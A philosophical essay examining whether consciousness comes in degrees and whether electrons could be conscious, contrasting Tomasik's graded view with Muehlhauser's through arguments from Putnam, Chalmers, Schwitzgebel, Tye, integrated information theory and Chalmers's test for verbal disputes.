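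A simplified calculation suggests that the pattern needn't be extremely complicated to make accidental copies unlikely. Suppose it has *n* parts and specifies, for each part, which of the others it affects. That makes *n*(*n* − 1) conditions. Suppose each has a one in two chance of being true by accident. If there are *N* objects in the universe, there are about *N*ⁿ ways to match objects to the parts, so we would expect about *N*ⁿ/2ⁿ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ accidental copies. If *N* is 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, a pattern with ten parts would have about 10⁷⁷³ copies, many of them sharing atoms. A pattern with 300 parts, about as many as *C. elegans* has neurons, would almost certainly have none.

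Real objects don't affect one another at random, and a pattern that left many of its connections unspecified would be much easier to find. Still, the calculation shows that accidental copies of a pattern can quickly go from very common to absent as the pattern grows.

### What it takes to have an organisation

So far, we have assumed that we can tell whether a system has a given organisation. In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary object such as a rock has the organisation of every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them.

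A very simple automaton alternates between two states, A and B. A rock is always changing slightly, so over four moments it passes through four different physical states, *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and *r*₄. If we count the rock as being in state A whenever it is in *r*₁ or *r*₃, and in state B whenever it is in *r*₂ or *r*₄, it goes through the sequence A, B, A, B, just as the automaton does. We could do the same for a far more complicated automaton, including one that describes a human brain.

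This is a problem for Tomasik as well as Muehlhauser. If consciousness depends on a system's organisation and a rock has the same organisation as a human brain, the rock should be as conscious as a human, but Tomasik thinks it is much less conscious.

The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam's labels describe only what the rock did, not what it would have done in a different state or with a different input. To implement an automaton, a system must also be disposed to follow the automaton's rules in situations that never arise. A ticket barrier that nobody uses all day still implements its rules, because it would have opened if someone had inserted a ticket.

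Chalmers realised that this wasn't quite enough, because a fairly simple object containing a clock and a dial could still implement too many automata. So he also required the automaton's states to have several parts. Each part must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and these physical parts must affect one another according to the automaton's rules.

St. Jules seems to reject the idea behind Chalmers's reply. He argues that if a loop always stops in practice, it shouldn't matter whether it could go on forever, because otherwise events that never happen would help determine whether a process is conscious. That does sound strange, but what a system would do depends on how it is built, which is a fact about the system as it is now. For example, a smoke alarm differs from an empty plastic case even if there is never a fire.

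Chalmers's requirements give good reason to deny that a rock has the organisation of a human brain, but they don't rule out very simple systems having the simplest features. If one of two connected neurons had fired at a different time, the other would have responded differently. Likewise, if one of two electrons had moved differently, so would the other. Muehlhauser can therefore use Chalmers's reply to exclude electrons only if consciousness requires a more complicated organisation than mutual influence. St. Jules suggests that we might count a system as performing a function only if it does so better than chance, but he isn't sure this would rule out panpsychism.

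### The Task Manager and the simple agent

Attention schema theory, developed by the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, provides two test cases. According to the theory, the brain has a simplified model of its own attention, called an attention schema. The model leaves out the physical details and describes attention as something intangible inside us, which is why we believe we have subjective experience.

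The first case is the Windows Task Manager, which shows how much of a computer's processing power each program is using. Following Tomasik, St. Jules suggests that the Task Manager may be a model of the computer's "attention", and so might make the computer conscious to some degree. He admits that this interpretation is a stretch and at best "sort of" true.

The second case is an artificial agent that Wilterson and Graziano (2021) trained to play a ball-catching game in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*. The agent, a neural network, had to keep a small "spotlight" of attention on the ball, and it had a simple model of what the spotlight was doing. Without this model, it was bad at learning the game. The model, its attention schema, therefore helped control attention, as the theory says ours does. The Task Manager doesn't do this, because it displays information for the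 user and Windows doesn't rely on the display to divide up processing time.

Wilterson and Graziano ask whether their agent is conscious and answer "Yes and no." It has a simple version of some of the information that may lead humans to believe they are conscious, so in that sense we could say it has a simple form of consciousness. But it has no complex thoughts and can't report anything. They say they want to make consciousness seem less mysterious, not to exaggerate what the agent can do.

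Their answer concerns a system that really has one of the features in their theory, although the answer sounds like the graded-fit account. Elsewhere, Graziano denies that having an attention schema is what makes someone conscious, and he thinks the content of the model matters. If a machine could speak and its model depicted its attention as a darting moray eel, it would tell us about an eel. A machine with no attention would still claim to be conscious if it modeled itself as containing a non-physical essence. By this standard, the Task Manager lacks the most important part, because its model contains only figures about programs.

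We can also test whether an artificial agent has a working attention schema by comparing it with a similar agent that lacks one. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) found that agents with a schema were better at judging what other agents were attending to. Their own attention was also easier for other agents to judge, and pairs of them did better at painting a scene together. These improvements weren't simply due to a more complex network. An attention schema is therefore a specific component with measurable effects, and an electron has no component we could remove to test for those effects.

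But a schema can be very simple. Doerig and colleagues think the small network argument may not apply to attention schema theory, because a model that describes attention as something intangible probably has to be fairly complex. They add that the argument might apply if a schema is just a map of where a system is concentrating its processing, and the ball-catching agent has something very like that. To exclude simple systems with this theory, Muehlhauser would have to say how much more than a map the model must contain. Tomasik would then ask why a system whose model contains slightly less shouldn't be slightly less conscious.

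## Arguments from gradual series, with and without borderline cases

Tomasik could ask the same question about a slightly simpler system, and then about one simpler still. If no single tiny change takes a system from some consciousness to none, a long enough series of such changes seems to lead from a person to an electron that is still conscious. Several philosophers have used such a series to argue for panpsychism or something close to it, but they start from a view of vagueness that Tomasik rejects.

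In its simplest form, the argument has three premises.

1. A human is conscious.
2. A series of tiny physical changes, such as the removal of one particle at a time, leads from a human to a single electron.
3. No tiny change turns a conscious system into a non-conscious one.

If a human is conscious, and removing one particle never makes a conscious system unconscious, it seems to follow that an electron is conscious. But the same reasoning would show that nobody is bald. A man with a full head of hair isn't bald, and plucking one hair never makes a man bald, so he still won't be bald after we pluck the last one. The series also works in reverse. If an electron isn't conscious, and adding one particle never makes a system conscious, then no human is conscious. The series gives no reason to start from one end rather than the other, so a panpsychist has to explain why consciousness differs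 from baldness.

### Schwitzgebel's four options

Muehlhauser borrows Eric Schwitzgebel's method of defining consciousness by example. In a 2021 blog post, *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel sets out four possible views about animals.

- Only humans are determinately conscious.
- Everything is determinately conscious.
- There is a sudden jump from animals that aren't conscious to animals that are.
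- Some animals are in between, as a colour can be between blue and green without determinately being either.

The view that only humans are conscious leads to another series, the one formed by our ancestors. In an earlier post, *One reason I'm worried about my concept* (2009), Schwitzgebel asks which of them had conscious experience, from early *Homo sapiens* back to the australopithecines. In *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false* (2023), he treats the human-only view as a version of the sudden-jump view, with a jump that might have happened between *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus*. He replaces it on the list with the view that nothing is conscious.

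He argues that most panpsychists still have to choose between a jump and indeterminacy. He doesn't try to refute panpsychism. He says it is highly counterintuitive, but he also thinks that something contrary to common sense must be true about consciousness. If every electron is conscious, we can ask whether every pair of electrons and every scattered set of particles is conscious too. If they all are, each particle in your body belongs to perhaps 10 to the power of 10⁷⁹ conscious systems. Panpsychists who reject this must separate conscious combinations from the rest, and the dividing line will be either sharp or vague.

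Tomasik can avoid that choice, because any set of particles, however scattered, is a point in thingspace and so has some fit. Schwitzgebel's argument for indeterminacy therefore isn't an argument against the graded-fit account. He addresses it to people who already reject panpsychism and accept a broadly scientific view of the mind.

### The case against a sudden jump

Schwitzgebel's next premise is that consciousness depends on things that come in degrees. If it requires flexible learning, we can ask how flexible. If it requires an animal to connect two events separated by a gap, we can ask how long the animal must remember the first one. In a later post, *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, he adds that a workspace might make information available to some other processes but not all. By contrast, an electron in an atom is either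 in the lowest energy level or not, if we set aside quantum states that combine several levels.

A gradual cause can still have a sudden effect. Water cools gradually and then freezes, and a wooden beam bends a little more with each kilogram and then snaps. Schwitzgebel replies that many things change together when water freezes. For example, you can then stand a coin on it or cut a block out of it. If consciousness arrived like this, we would expect memory, attention and behaviour to change suddenly at the same moment.

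People sometimes become conscious when they wake up, but they also have experiences while they dream, so waking isn't generally the point at which consciousness begins. People can sometimes be conscious under general anaesthesia, and there seem to be various states between being anaesthetised and being fully awake. Biologists also don't find that animals divide into one group with all the signs of consciousness and another with none.

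Schwitzgebel objects to the idea that consciousness always switches on suddenly even though nothing else changes much. He argues that this would separate consciousness from whatever produces it, and from all our evidence for it. It would also make consciousness seem unimportant, since its sudden arrival would hardly affect what an animal does.

The jump might instead be very small. Schwitzgebel compares having consciousness, on this view, to having money. A millionaire and someone with a single penny both have some, unlike a person with nothing. Similarly, a sea anemone might have a tiny amount of consciousness and a stone none. He asks which animal would have the least. A lizard has quite complex vision, so if it sees consciously at all, he expects its experience to contain more than a single grey dot. The same goes for ants and snails. If we keep looking for simpler systems, we end up close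 to panpsychism, as Chalmers did when he considered whether a thermostat might be conscious.

This part of the argument is weaker. It assumes that an animal with complex vision would have complex visual experience if it had any. But blindsight suggests that much visual processing can happen without experience, so a lizard might do most of its seeing unconsciously and experience very little. Schwitzgebel finds it odd to suppose that such an animal has so little consciousness, but he has already granted that the truth about consciousness is likely to be odd.

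He concludes that there are probably borderline cases somewhere, without insisting on any particular one. Possible examples are snails and human fetuses at some stage of development. Another is an image shown briefly before a mask. People usually see the image consciously if it appears for 200 milliseconds, and usually don't if it appears for only 30. At some duration in between, it may be indeterminate whether they consciously experience it.

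We may hesitate over whether an animal is conscious only because we know too little about it, so our hesitation isn't enough to identify a borderline case. Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, describes octopuses, fish and frogs as borderline conscious because they seem neither definitely conscious nor definitely not. But Chin points out that this leaves open whether there is a fact of the matter. We expect scientists to find out more about whether octopuses are conscious, but nobody expects them to discover how many hairs a man needs in order not to be bald.

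### Whether borderline consciousness makes sense

The main objection to indeterminacy is that nobody can imagine a borderline case. In 2009, Schwitzgebel could picture a man gradually going bald, or a bottle hanging half out of a backpack, but he couldn't imagine a creature for which it was vague whether it had any experience. A review of Michael Tye's *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares consciousness to a light, which may be dim but is still definitely on.

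Michael Antony develops this difficulty into an argument, which Schwitzgebel summarises. To understand a vague concept properly, we must be able to imagine a series of cases in which something changes gradually, such as the amount of hair in the case of baldness. Antony thinks nothing plays this role for consciousness. A point of view can't, because anything that has one is already conscious, and neither can brain structure, because our concept of consciousness is neutral about whether consciousness is physical.

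Antony's conclusion about consciousness itself is more cautious. *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (Antony 2006) argues that if our concept of a conscious state is both sharp and correct, then common versions of functionalism are false, as are versions of dualism that tie consciousness to complex physical properties. A functionalist could accept this conditional and deny that the concept is correct.

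Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, argues that for every borderline case of a vague word, there is a description that would show a fully competent speaker what makes it borderline. For example, "five feet ten" does this for "tall" in a room of ordinary European men. He then turns to zombies, imaginary creatures physically identical to us but without any experience. Suppose we have a complete physical description of a fish. If we can conceive of a creature that matches the description and has no experience, the description can't show us that the fish is a borderline case of being conscious, because it doesn't rule out that the fish has no experience at all.

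According to Simon, descriptions of experience don't help either. A description of someone slowly falling asleep is compatible with their experience ending at an exact moment that nobody noticed. He concludes that if zombies are conceivable and his claim about vague words is true, it can never be vague whether a creature is conscious.

Neither Tomasik nor Muehlhauser has to accept this, because type-A physicalists deny that zombies are conceivable once we properly understand the physical and functional facts. Simon also allows that experience can vary in intensity, so on his view consciousness could come in degrees without being vague, as mass does.

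In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Panpsychism*, Tye (2023) rejects both degrees and borderline cases of consciousness. A dental patient whose anaesthetic hasn't fully worked may be unsure whether the drill causes pain or only pressure, but is definitely feeling something. Tye thinks that in every supposed borderline case, it may be indeterminate what the subject is experiencing, but not whether they are having an experience.

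Michael Tye used to think that consciousness could have borderline cases, as Schwitzgebel notes in *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021). In 1996 Tye gave the example of someone listening through headphones to quieter and quieter sounds, until they no longer know whether they are hearing one. He now says that such a person is still hearing something, namely silence. He cites an experiment in which people judged one long sound to last longer than two short ones separated by a gap, although the total length was the same. People made the same mistake when the experimenters replaced the sounds with silences and the gap with a noise.

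The experiment gives Tye some reason to say that we can hear silence. But the person with the headphones is wide awake and having many other experiences, so the example can't show whether every creature is either definitely conscious or definitely not. A snail might have no definite experience of anything, including silence.

### How much our imagination can tell us

Schwitzgebel now thinks it is unreasonable to demand that we imagine a borderline case of consciousness. If a snail is a borderline case, there isn't determinately anything it is like to be one, but as soon as we imagine some experience, we are imagining a clear case of consciousness. He compares this to looking at a crowd through a filter that shows only people who are definitely bald. The filter would hide anyone who was borderline bald.

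He also thinks our concept of consciousness may be incomplete. People in 1500 could pick out gold and living things without understanding what either was. They might have thought that lead and gold had intermediate cases between them, and that a sharp line separated living from non-living things. They would have been more or less wrong about both, though their words still referred to real things.

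Tye rejects this comparison. He says we can easily imagine discovering that gold isn't really yellow, but we can't even begin to imagine borderline consciousness. He thinks we can know that consciousness has no borderline cases just by reflecting on it, the same way we know that no surface can be red and green all over.

So the disagreement depends partly on how much we can learn about consciousness by reflecting on it. Muehlhauser's illusionism gives him a particular reason to side with Schwitzgebel. If introspection misleads us about what our experiences are like, it could also make the boundary of consciousness seem sharper than it is.

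Schwitzgebel's reply removes an objection to borderline cases but doesn't give us a reason to believe they exist. That reason has to come from his argument that consciousness depends on things that vary gradually.

### From no borderline cases to panpsychism

Someone who rejects both borderline cases and a sudden jump has few options left. Since we are conscious, they may be tempted to conclude that everything is conscious, or at least contains whatever makes us conscious.

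Philip Goff took this route in his 2013 chapter "Orthodox Property Dualism + the Linguistic Theory of Vagueness = Panpsychism". Property dualists think that experience is a real feature of the world beyond the physical facts. On the linguistic theory, a word is vague because speakers haven't chosen between several precise meanings it could have. As Schwitzgebel explains the argument, if our own experience reveals the nature of consciousness to us, we should be able to work out all the precise meanings of "conscious" just by thinking. We can do this for "bald" by choosing a number of hairs, but we don't seem able to do anything similar for "conscious". Goff rejects vagueness about consciousness on roughly these grounds and accepts panpsychism instead.

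Schwitzgebel doubts that knowing what something is would tell us how to settle its borderline cases. A chemist may know that gold is the element whose atoms have 79 protons and still be unsure whether an atom in the middle of splitting counts as gold.

Tye concludes instead that consciousness was there from the start, in the basic particles. He considers the theory that consciousness is a brain oscillation of about 40 cycles per second. "About 40" is vague, and so is every other plausible physical candidate, so if consciousness is sharp, it can't be any of them. But if consciousness isn't physical and appeared at some stage of evolution, something radically new must have emerged without any explanation, which Tye finds very hard to believe.

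Tye then modifies this view. He says the particles don't have experiences such as seeing red, but have a simpler property, "consciousness*", which is always either present or absent. A state is conscious if it has this property and also represents something, as an experience of red represents red. Consciousness* passes from the particles to a larger system only when the system's states are in a global workspace. Rocks have no workspace, so they aren't conscious. Tye explicitly rejects the view that everything is conscious, so his view is at most a close relative of Tomasik's.

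There are also borderline cases of having a workspace, which seems to bring the vagueness back. Tye replies that consciousness* is transferred only when a system definitely has a workspace, just as a nightclub that admits only good-looking people turns away borderline cases. But it can be unclear whether someone is definitely good-looking. And if the transfer happens at an exact point, a tiny change in the brain suddenly makes the whole system conscious. Tye says a law of nature governs the transfer, but someone who believes that consciousness emerged suddenly could also appeal to a law.

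Luke Roelofs goes further than Tye in *Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe*, a post on The Brains Blog. Roelofs's series runs from matter organised like a brain to matter organised like a table leg. Between any two arrangements there is another that resembles each of them more than they resemble each other, so any sharp line between conscious and unconscious matter would be arbitrary. Roelofs also thinks a fuzzy line makes sense only for a property that we can analyse in terms of something more basic, as we analyse baldness in terms of hair. Panpsychists usually hold that consciousness is a basic property of the universe, like mass, so they can't accept a fuzzy line either.

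Roelofs concludes that every combination of conscious parts is conscious, including a table, the air in a room and the solar system. Roelofs thinks that overlapping systems share their experiences, so this needn't mean that the universe contains more consciousness than we thought. For example, you and your brain can both be conscious without there being twice as much consciousness.

Roelofs applies this only to bare experience, without attention, memory or reflection. Only some systems have the richer kind of consciousness that people usually have in mind, and its boundaries are fuzzy. Roelofs thinks people who ask whether fish are conscious usually want to know whether fish have this richer kind, so the panpsychist's "yes" doesn't answer their question.

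### Why these arguments don't support Tomasik

| | Can it be vague whether something is conscious? | What is conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| Schwitzgebel | Yes | Some systems, with others on the borderline |
| Goff (2013) | No | Panpsychism |
| Tye | No | Systems with a global workspace; basic particles have only consciousness* |
| Roelofs | Not for bare experience | Every combination of conscious parts |
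| Muehlhauser | Yes | Some systems, but not electrons |
| Tomasik | Yes, in everyday use | Every system, to some degree |

Goff, Tye and Roelofs reach their conclusions by denying that consciousness, or its most basic ingredient, is vague. Tomasik agrees with Muehlhauser that it is vague which systems we should call conscious. To use the three philosophers' arguments, Tomasik would have to give up that view and treat consciousness as a basic property of the world, which his physicalism rules out. Their arguments, even if sound, therefore don't support the graded-fit account.

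Muehlhauser's view is a version of the indeterminacy option. According to Schwitzgebel, elementary particles are determinately not conscious on this option. As we remove particles from a human, we eventually reach systems that are neither clearly conscious nor clearly nonconscious, and later we reach systems that are clearly nonconscious. No single step has to take us from a clearly conscious system to a clearly nonconscious one. Tomasik could ask exactly where the borderline cases end and the clearly nonconscious ones begin. There may be no exact place, but we can say the same about baldness without concluding that a man with a full head of hair is slightly bald.

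Another kind of indeterminacy might seem to help Tomasik. Schwitzgebel quotes the philosopher David Papineau's example of people who have a word for whale oil and start using a petroleum product that looks and works the same. There may be no answer to whether the old word covers the new product, even though the product isn't halfway along any scale. Papineau thinks "conscious" is similar, because nothing settles whether it refers to a type of brain state or to the type of functional state that normally accompanies that brain state.

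If one acceptable meaning of "conscious" covered every physical system, it would be indeterminate whether electrons are conscious, and Muehlhauser's clear "no" would be wrong. But the meanings Papineau considers all involve states of brains or of systems that represent things. Tomasik would again need the argument from thingspace to add a meaning that covers electrons.

### Continuity and an exact zero

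The psychologist Max Velmans makes a more general case for continuity. He contrasts theories on which consciousness first appeared at some point in evolution with theories on which it existed in some form from the beginning and became more complex as matter did. He favours the latter, which don't have to explain why consciousness appeared at one point and not another.

A smooth increase can start from zero, just as a smooth decline can end there. During a solar eclipse, the moon moves steadily across the sky, and the share of the sun it covers rises smoothly from zero. The sun and moon each look about half a degree wide, so the moon covers none of the sun until their centres are within about half a degree of each other.

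The eclipse also involves neither kind of jump that Schwitzgebel considers, because it has no sudden large change and no smallest possible amount to correspond to the penny. If consciousness grew like this, some creatures would still have hardly any, so Schwitzgebel's question about which animals those are would remain. But Velmans's preference for continuity wouldn't be a reason to think that electrons have any consciousness.

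## What kind of panpsychism this is, and whether the dispute is only about words

Most panpsychist philosophers who say that electrons are conscious mean that electrons have a property that physics leaves out. Tomasik doesn't think physics leaves anything out. When he attributes a trace of consciousness to an electron, he is describing what the electron does in words we usually reserve for minds, and he calls this "a kind of poetry".

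A blog post, SelfAwarePatterns' *Fundamental and naturalistic panpsychism*, calls the more common view "fundamental panpsychism" and views like Tomasik's "naturalistic panpsychism".

### Experience as the inner nature of matter

A leading form of fundamental panpsychism is Russellian panpsychism, which develops an idea that Bertrand Russell published in 1927. Physicists can tell us that an electron repels other electrons and attracts positrons. This describes how the electron behaves, but not what it is in itself. Russellian panpsychists think that in itself it has some very simple kind of experience.

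Their main evidence is the brain. If dualism is false, the matter in our brains involves experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philip Goff argues that this is our only clue to the inner nature of matter, so the simplest guess is that other matter is similar. The view would also explain how experience can affect behaviour. Dualists find this difficult to explain, because if every physical event already has a physical cause, there is nothing left for a separate mind to cause. But if pain is the inner nature of a brain state, then pain causes whatever that brain state causes.

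Tomasik doubts that matter has an inner nature of this kind. If it affected an electron's behaviour, a full description of that behaviour would already include it. If it had no effect, it would explain nothing physical, like a soul that never interacts with the body. He can picture little balls of feeling, but he thinks this makes no more sense than picturing particles of good luck coming off a four-leaf clover.

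Russellian panpsychists reply that there must be more to matter than behaviour. To be flammable is to be disposed to burn. If burning is in turn only a disposition to cause something else, and so on for ever, we never find out what anything is. Russell complained that all things would then be "each other's washing". Tomasik admits that he is more confused about whether the world could consist only of structure than about consciousness. But even if matter has an inner nature, it needn't be experience, and might be something we have no idea of.

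### How small minds could make a large one

The hardest problem for Russellian panpsychism is the combination problem, the problem of explaining how the simple experiences of many particles could add up to the experience of one person. In 1890 William James imagined packing a hundred feelings together as closely as possible. Each would remain the same feeling. If the whole group had a feeling too, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling, and nobody could deduce it from the other hundred.

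The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two newer versions. Sam Coleman argues that a point of view consists partly in what it leaves out. If your mind and mine combined into a larger one, it would need to have only your experiences and also only mine, which is contradictory. Goff asks us to imagine a creature physically just like a human, whose particles all have experiences but which has none as a whole. If such a creature is possible, our particles' experiences can't fully account for ours. Some panpsychists reject physicalism because they can imagine a human body without any experience. Goff's argument is awkward for them because it has the same form as their own.

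Goff made a related objection in 2009 about a person he calls Clare. Even if her particles are conscious, their experience is presumably nothing like the experience we ordinarily suppose she has, so we would still have to explain Clare's own experience.

Tomasik thinks this objection doesn't apply to his view, because he doesn't build Clare's consciousness out of her particles' consciousness. Clare as a whole carries out one kind of processing, her parts carry out other kinds, and the larger systems she belongs to carry out still others. On his view, each of these systems has the consciousness that goes with its processing. He notes that Goff admits functionalists wouldn't accept the argument.

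He gives an example of how little a part has to resemble a person. He once carried flies outside in a plastic bag and wondered whether this was what it felt like to be a proton pump, which moves protons across a cell membrane. He decided it wasn't, because the pump has no vision, no sense of effort and no understanding of what it is doing, and would need a great deal of extra machinery to have any of these.

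The combination problem therefore doesn't arise for Tomasik in its usual form. A traffic jam can move backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. We don't have to explain how small backward movements combine, because there aren't any. Once we know what all the cars are doing, we know what the jam is doing. Similarly, if Clare's consciousness is just what her brain does, anyone who knows how her particles interact knows everything needed to work it out. As a type-A physicalist, Tomasik would deny that we can coherently imagine Goff's creature.

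As a result, he loses the usual reason for believing in panpsychism. Russellian panpsychists attribute experience to electrons because they think it will help explain ours. On Tomasik's view, the electron's trace of consciousness doesn't help with this. If we decided that electrons had none, our explanation of Clare's experience would stay the same. He also can't use the argument from the inner nature of matter, since he rejects its starting point. That leaves his own arguments about concepts and computation. Anyone who doubts that processing alone can amount to experience will still have that doubt about Clare. Tomasik remarks that the combination problem sounds a lot like the ordinary problem of how physical parts could produce experience.

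### Integrated information

Integrated information theory, a prominent theory in neuroscience, also implies a kind of panpsychism, but it allows some systems to have no consciousness at all. Its central quantity, phi, depends on how much information a system's present state carries about its own previous and next states. It also depends on how much of this information we would lose if we divided the system in two and cut all the connections running from one half to the other (Mørch 2018, *Is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness Compatible with Russellian Panpsychism?*).

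A simplified example shows how phi can be zero. Suppose A and B are switches, and each copies the other's last position. If we know both positions now, we can work out both positions a moment ago and a moment from now. If we cut either connection, we lose information because we can no longer predict the switch it led to, so phi is above zero. Now suppose that B copies A but nothing runs from B to A. Phi depends on the cut that loses the least information, and cutting from B to A loses none because there is no connection in that direction, so phi is zero. The same is true of any purely feedforward network, however large, because nothing runs from its later stages back to its earlier ones.

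The theory therefore has both degrees of consciousness and a required feature. A brain can have more phi than a pair of switches, but a system without loops has none. Muehlhauser's account needs this structure, although the requirement is far too easy to meet for his purposes, since two neurons can meet it. The theory also shows that a graded account of consciousness need not give everything some. A feedforward network might resemble a brain in many ways, and so be fairly near it in thingspace, yet have zero phi.

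A high enough phi isn't sufficient for consciousness either. According to a principle called Exclusion, a system is conscious as a whole only if it has more phi than any of its parts or any larger system it belongs to. If Clare's brain is conscious, her neurons aren't, and neither is her family. Tomasik thinks her brain, her neurons and her family all have some consciousness.

Mørch gives a reason to want such a limit. If every collection of things had a mind, two people having a fight would together have one. Each thinks the other is wrong, so the joint mind would seem to hold both thoughts at once. Tomasik can answer that the pair as a system doesn't do the sort of processing that makes up either thought, any more than the proton pump does the sort that makes up carrying flies. But he has to say that the pair has some consciousness of its own.

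It is less clear what the theory implies about electrons. The neuroscientist Christof Koch wrote that "even simple matter has a modicum of Φ" and gave the example of protons and neutrons, each of which consists of three quarks. But the theory defines phi only for systems with separate parts, and physicists now tend to regard particles as disturbances in continuous fields. Mørch cites a proposal by Barrett for extending the theory, under which an isolated electron would have some phi. Other extensions might give a different result.

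Mørch also argues that integrated information theory and Russellian panpsychism are incompatible as they stand. If we replaced a brain's carbon-based neurons with silicon ones that worked in the same way, the theory implies that the person's experience would stay the same, provided phi is highest at the level of neurons. Russellian panpsychists think that experience is the inner nature that makes matter behave as it does. Carbon and silicon behave differently, so on their view there must be a difference in experience somewhere. It can't be in the atoms, because Exclusion denies that parts of a conscious brain have experiences of their own. Mørch suggests a slight change to the theory to remove the conflict. Tomasik avoids the problem because he can say that the two brains process information in the same way while their atoms do different things.

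| View | What is consciousness? | Can a system as a whole have exactly none? | Can a whole and its parts both be conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russellian panpsychism | The inner nature of matter | Yes, on most versions: a rock has none, but its particles have some | On some versions |
| Integrated information theory | Something that goes with integrated information | Yes | No |
| Tomasik's view | A way of regarding what a system does | No | Yes |

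### Dreamless sleep

Everyone seems to have first-hand evidence that a brain can be unconscious, because we apparently experience nothing during part of our sleep. If a whole human brain can have no experience, it seems strange to attribute some to a stone.

Tomasik offers four replies. The first is that sleep without rapid eye movements, which people often equate with dreamless sleep, isn't always unconscious. People have dreams and night terrors during it, and see images as they drift off. This shortens the unconscious periods, but he grants that some still seem to remain.

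He also suggests that during those periods we might have an extremely low degree of consciousness, which we call none. Brain waves in deep sleep often run at less than one cycle per second, compared with about 40 for some waves that accompany waking experience, so any experience during deep sleep might be much slower. Muehlhauser would describe the same brain as having no experience. Someone who wakes up remembering nothing can't tell us which description is right.

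Another possibility is that we have experiences in deep sleep and forget them, as we forget most dreams. Tomasik has no data on this and calls it perhaps unlikely. Even if it were true, it would be little evidence that electrons are conscious, because a sleeping human brain is still a very complicated system. Much the same applies to his remaining suggestion, that parts of the sleeping brain may be conscious in ways the sleeper can't access.

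Integrated information theorists have to explain sleep too, because phi falls in a sleeping brain but doesn't reach zero. They could say that sleepers have a dim experience they can't remember or report. Mørch objects that it isn't obvious why low phi should prevent memory, and that the same explanation would be worrying if it applied to patients under anaesthetic. She prefers to explain sleep by Exclusion: the phi of the whole brain area may fall below that of some of its parts, so that one mind breaks up into many tiny ones. Nobody yet knows whether it falls that far, because phi is hard to measure.

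Tomasik can't use this explanation, because he thinks wholes and parts are conscious at the same time. He has to say that the sleeping brain as a whole still has some consciousness. A very small amount would probably go unnoticed, so sleep doesn't refute him. But it doesn't support him either, and it fits at least as well with the view that consciousness depends on particular kinds of processing.

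### People who feel no pain

In *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, Magnus Vinding argues from a different kind of absence. Some people have genetic conditions that seem to prevent them from feeling any pain or suffering. Their brains contain as many particles, chemical reactions and electrical signals as anyone else's, so none of these seems to be enough for suffering.

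Vinding responds to the objection that these people may suffer in some part of the brain they can't access. He answers that the experiences they can access also involve countless particles and signals, and those experiences aren't painful. He adds that the point doesn't depend on rare genetic conditions, since anyone who is comfortable for a moment is evidence that brain activity can occur without noticeable suffering.

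Vinding supports this with biologists' finding that pain depends on specific genes and structures in the nervous system. He compares suffering to wanting to go to a Taylor Swift concert to share it with one's Instagram followers. Nobody thinks an electron might have that wish, because we know that having it requires advanced abilities and an understanding of human culture. Vinding agrees that suffering is a much broader kind of experience, but he thinks it also depends on complicated structures, and that we don't notice how complicated they are.

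This is a better argument against widespread suffering than against widespread consciousness. A woman who feels no pain can still taste coffee and see the sky, so her case shows that a system can be conscious without suffering, but not that any system lacks consciousness. We could make the same argument about taste, using people who can't taste, or about any other particular experience. A panpsychist can accept all of these arguments, because she claims only that everything has some experience or other. A counterexample would be a person with no experience at all, which brings us back to the case of sleep.

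Even as an argument about suffering, it works only if the suffering of the parts would show up in the experience of the whole. Tomasik's reply about Clare implies that it needn't. A comfortable person's neurons might be very slightly distressed without her feeling it, just as a cheerful crowd may include someone with a headache. If so, Vinding's evidence doesn't count against the idea that the parts suffer, but no one's experience is evidence for it either. To defend the idea, Tomasik has to rely on the argument from thingspace, which also implies that everything slightly fits "pleasure" and "trombone".

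### Banning the word "conscious"

If no observation of sleepers or painless people can decide between a tiny amount of consciousness and none, Muehlhauser and Tomasik may disagree only about a word. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what some expression means. In an example he takes from James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the tree between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. People who disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel have nothing left to argue about once they distinguish these meanings.

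Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word and its synonyms, then see whether the two sides can still state part of their disagreement. When they disagree about what something is, he suggests giving each side's meaning a new name. Here, we could call a system "near-conscious" if it is a finite distance from the typical conscious system, and "feature-conscious" if it has whatever features make the clear examples conscious, interacting in the right way.

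Muehlhauser can agree that an electron is near-conscious, but he would deny that it is feature-conscious. Tomasik might say that it is very slightly feature-conscious, because it has a trace of self-monitoring. We then have to ban "self-monitoring" too, and ask whether the electron keeps a record of its earlier states or whether one part of it controls another. These are questions about what electrons do, and the two men have no reason to answer them differently. The same seems to be true however many more words we ban.

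One of Tomasik's colleagues at the Foundational Research Institute saw the disagreement in much the same way. In an online discussion, the colleague said it was about whether anything less than infinitely far from the concept of consciousness should be recognised as fitting the definition to some degree, not about questions such as why consciousness seems so hard to explain. The colleague added that most researchers there leaned towards functionalism and the view that consciousness as we usually conceive of it doesn't exist, but were more sceptical of Tomasik's refusal to draw hard boundaries. So people can share nearly all of his philosophy of mind and still say that an electron has no consciousness.

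The one disagreement that remains under the ban is whether to care about electrons. When Chalmers applies his test to free will, he finds that some people who argue about it are really arguing about moral responsibility. The dispute about consciousness may likewise be partly about moral concern. To check whether one dispute is part of another, Chalmers asks what would happen to the second if the parties resolved the first. If Muehlhauser and Tomasik agreed that electrons don't matter at all, Tomasik would have to agree that electrons aren't conscious, because on the definition he favours, a thing is conscious to the degree that we feel moral concern about it. If they agreed instead that electrons matter slightly, Muehlhauser would have to agree that electrons are slightly conscious, provided that only conscious beings matter.

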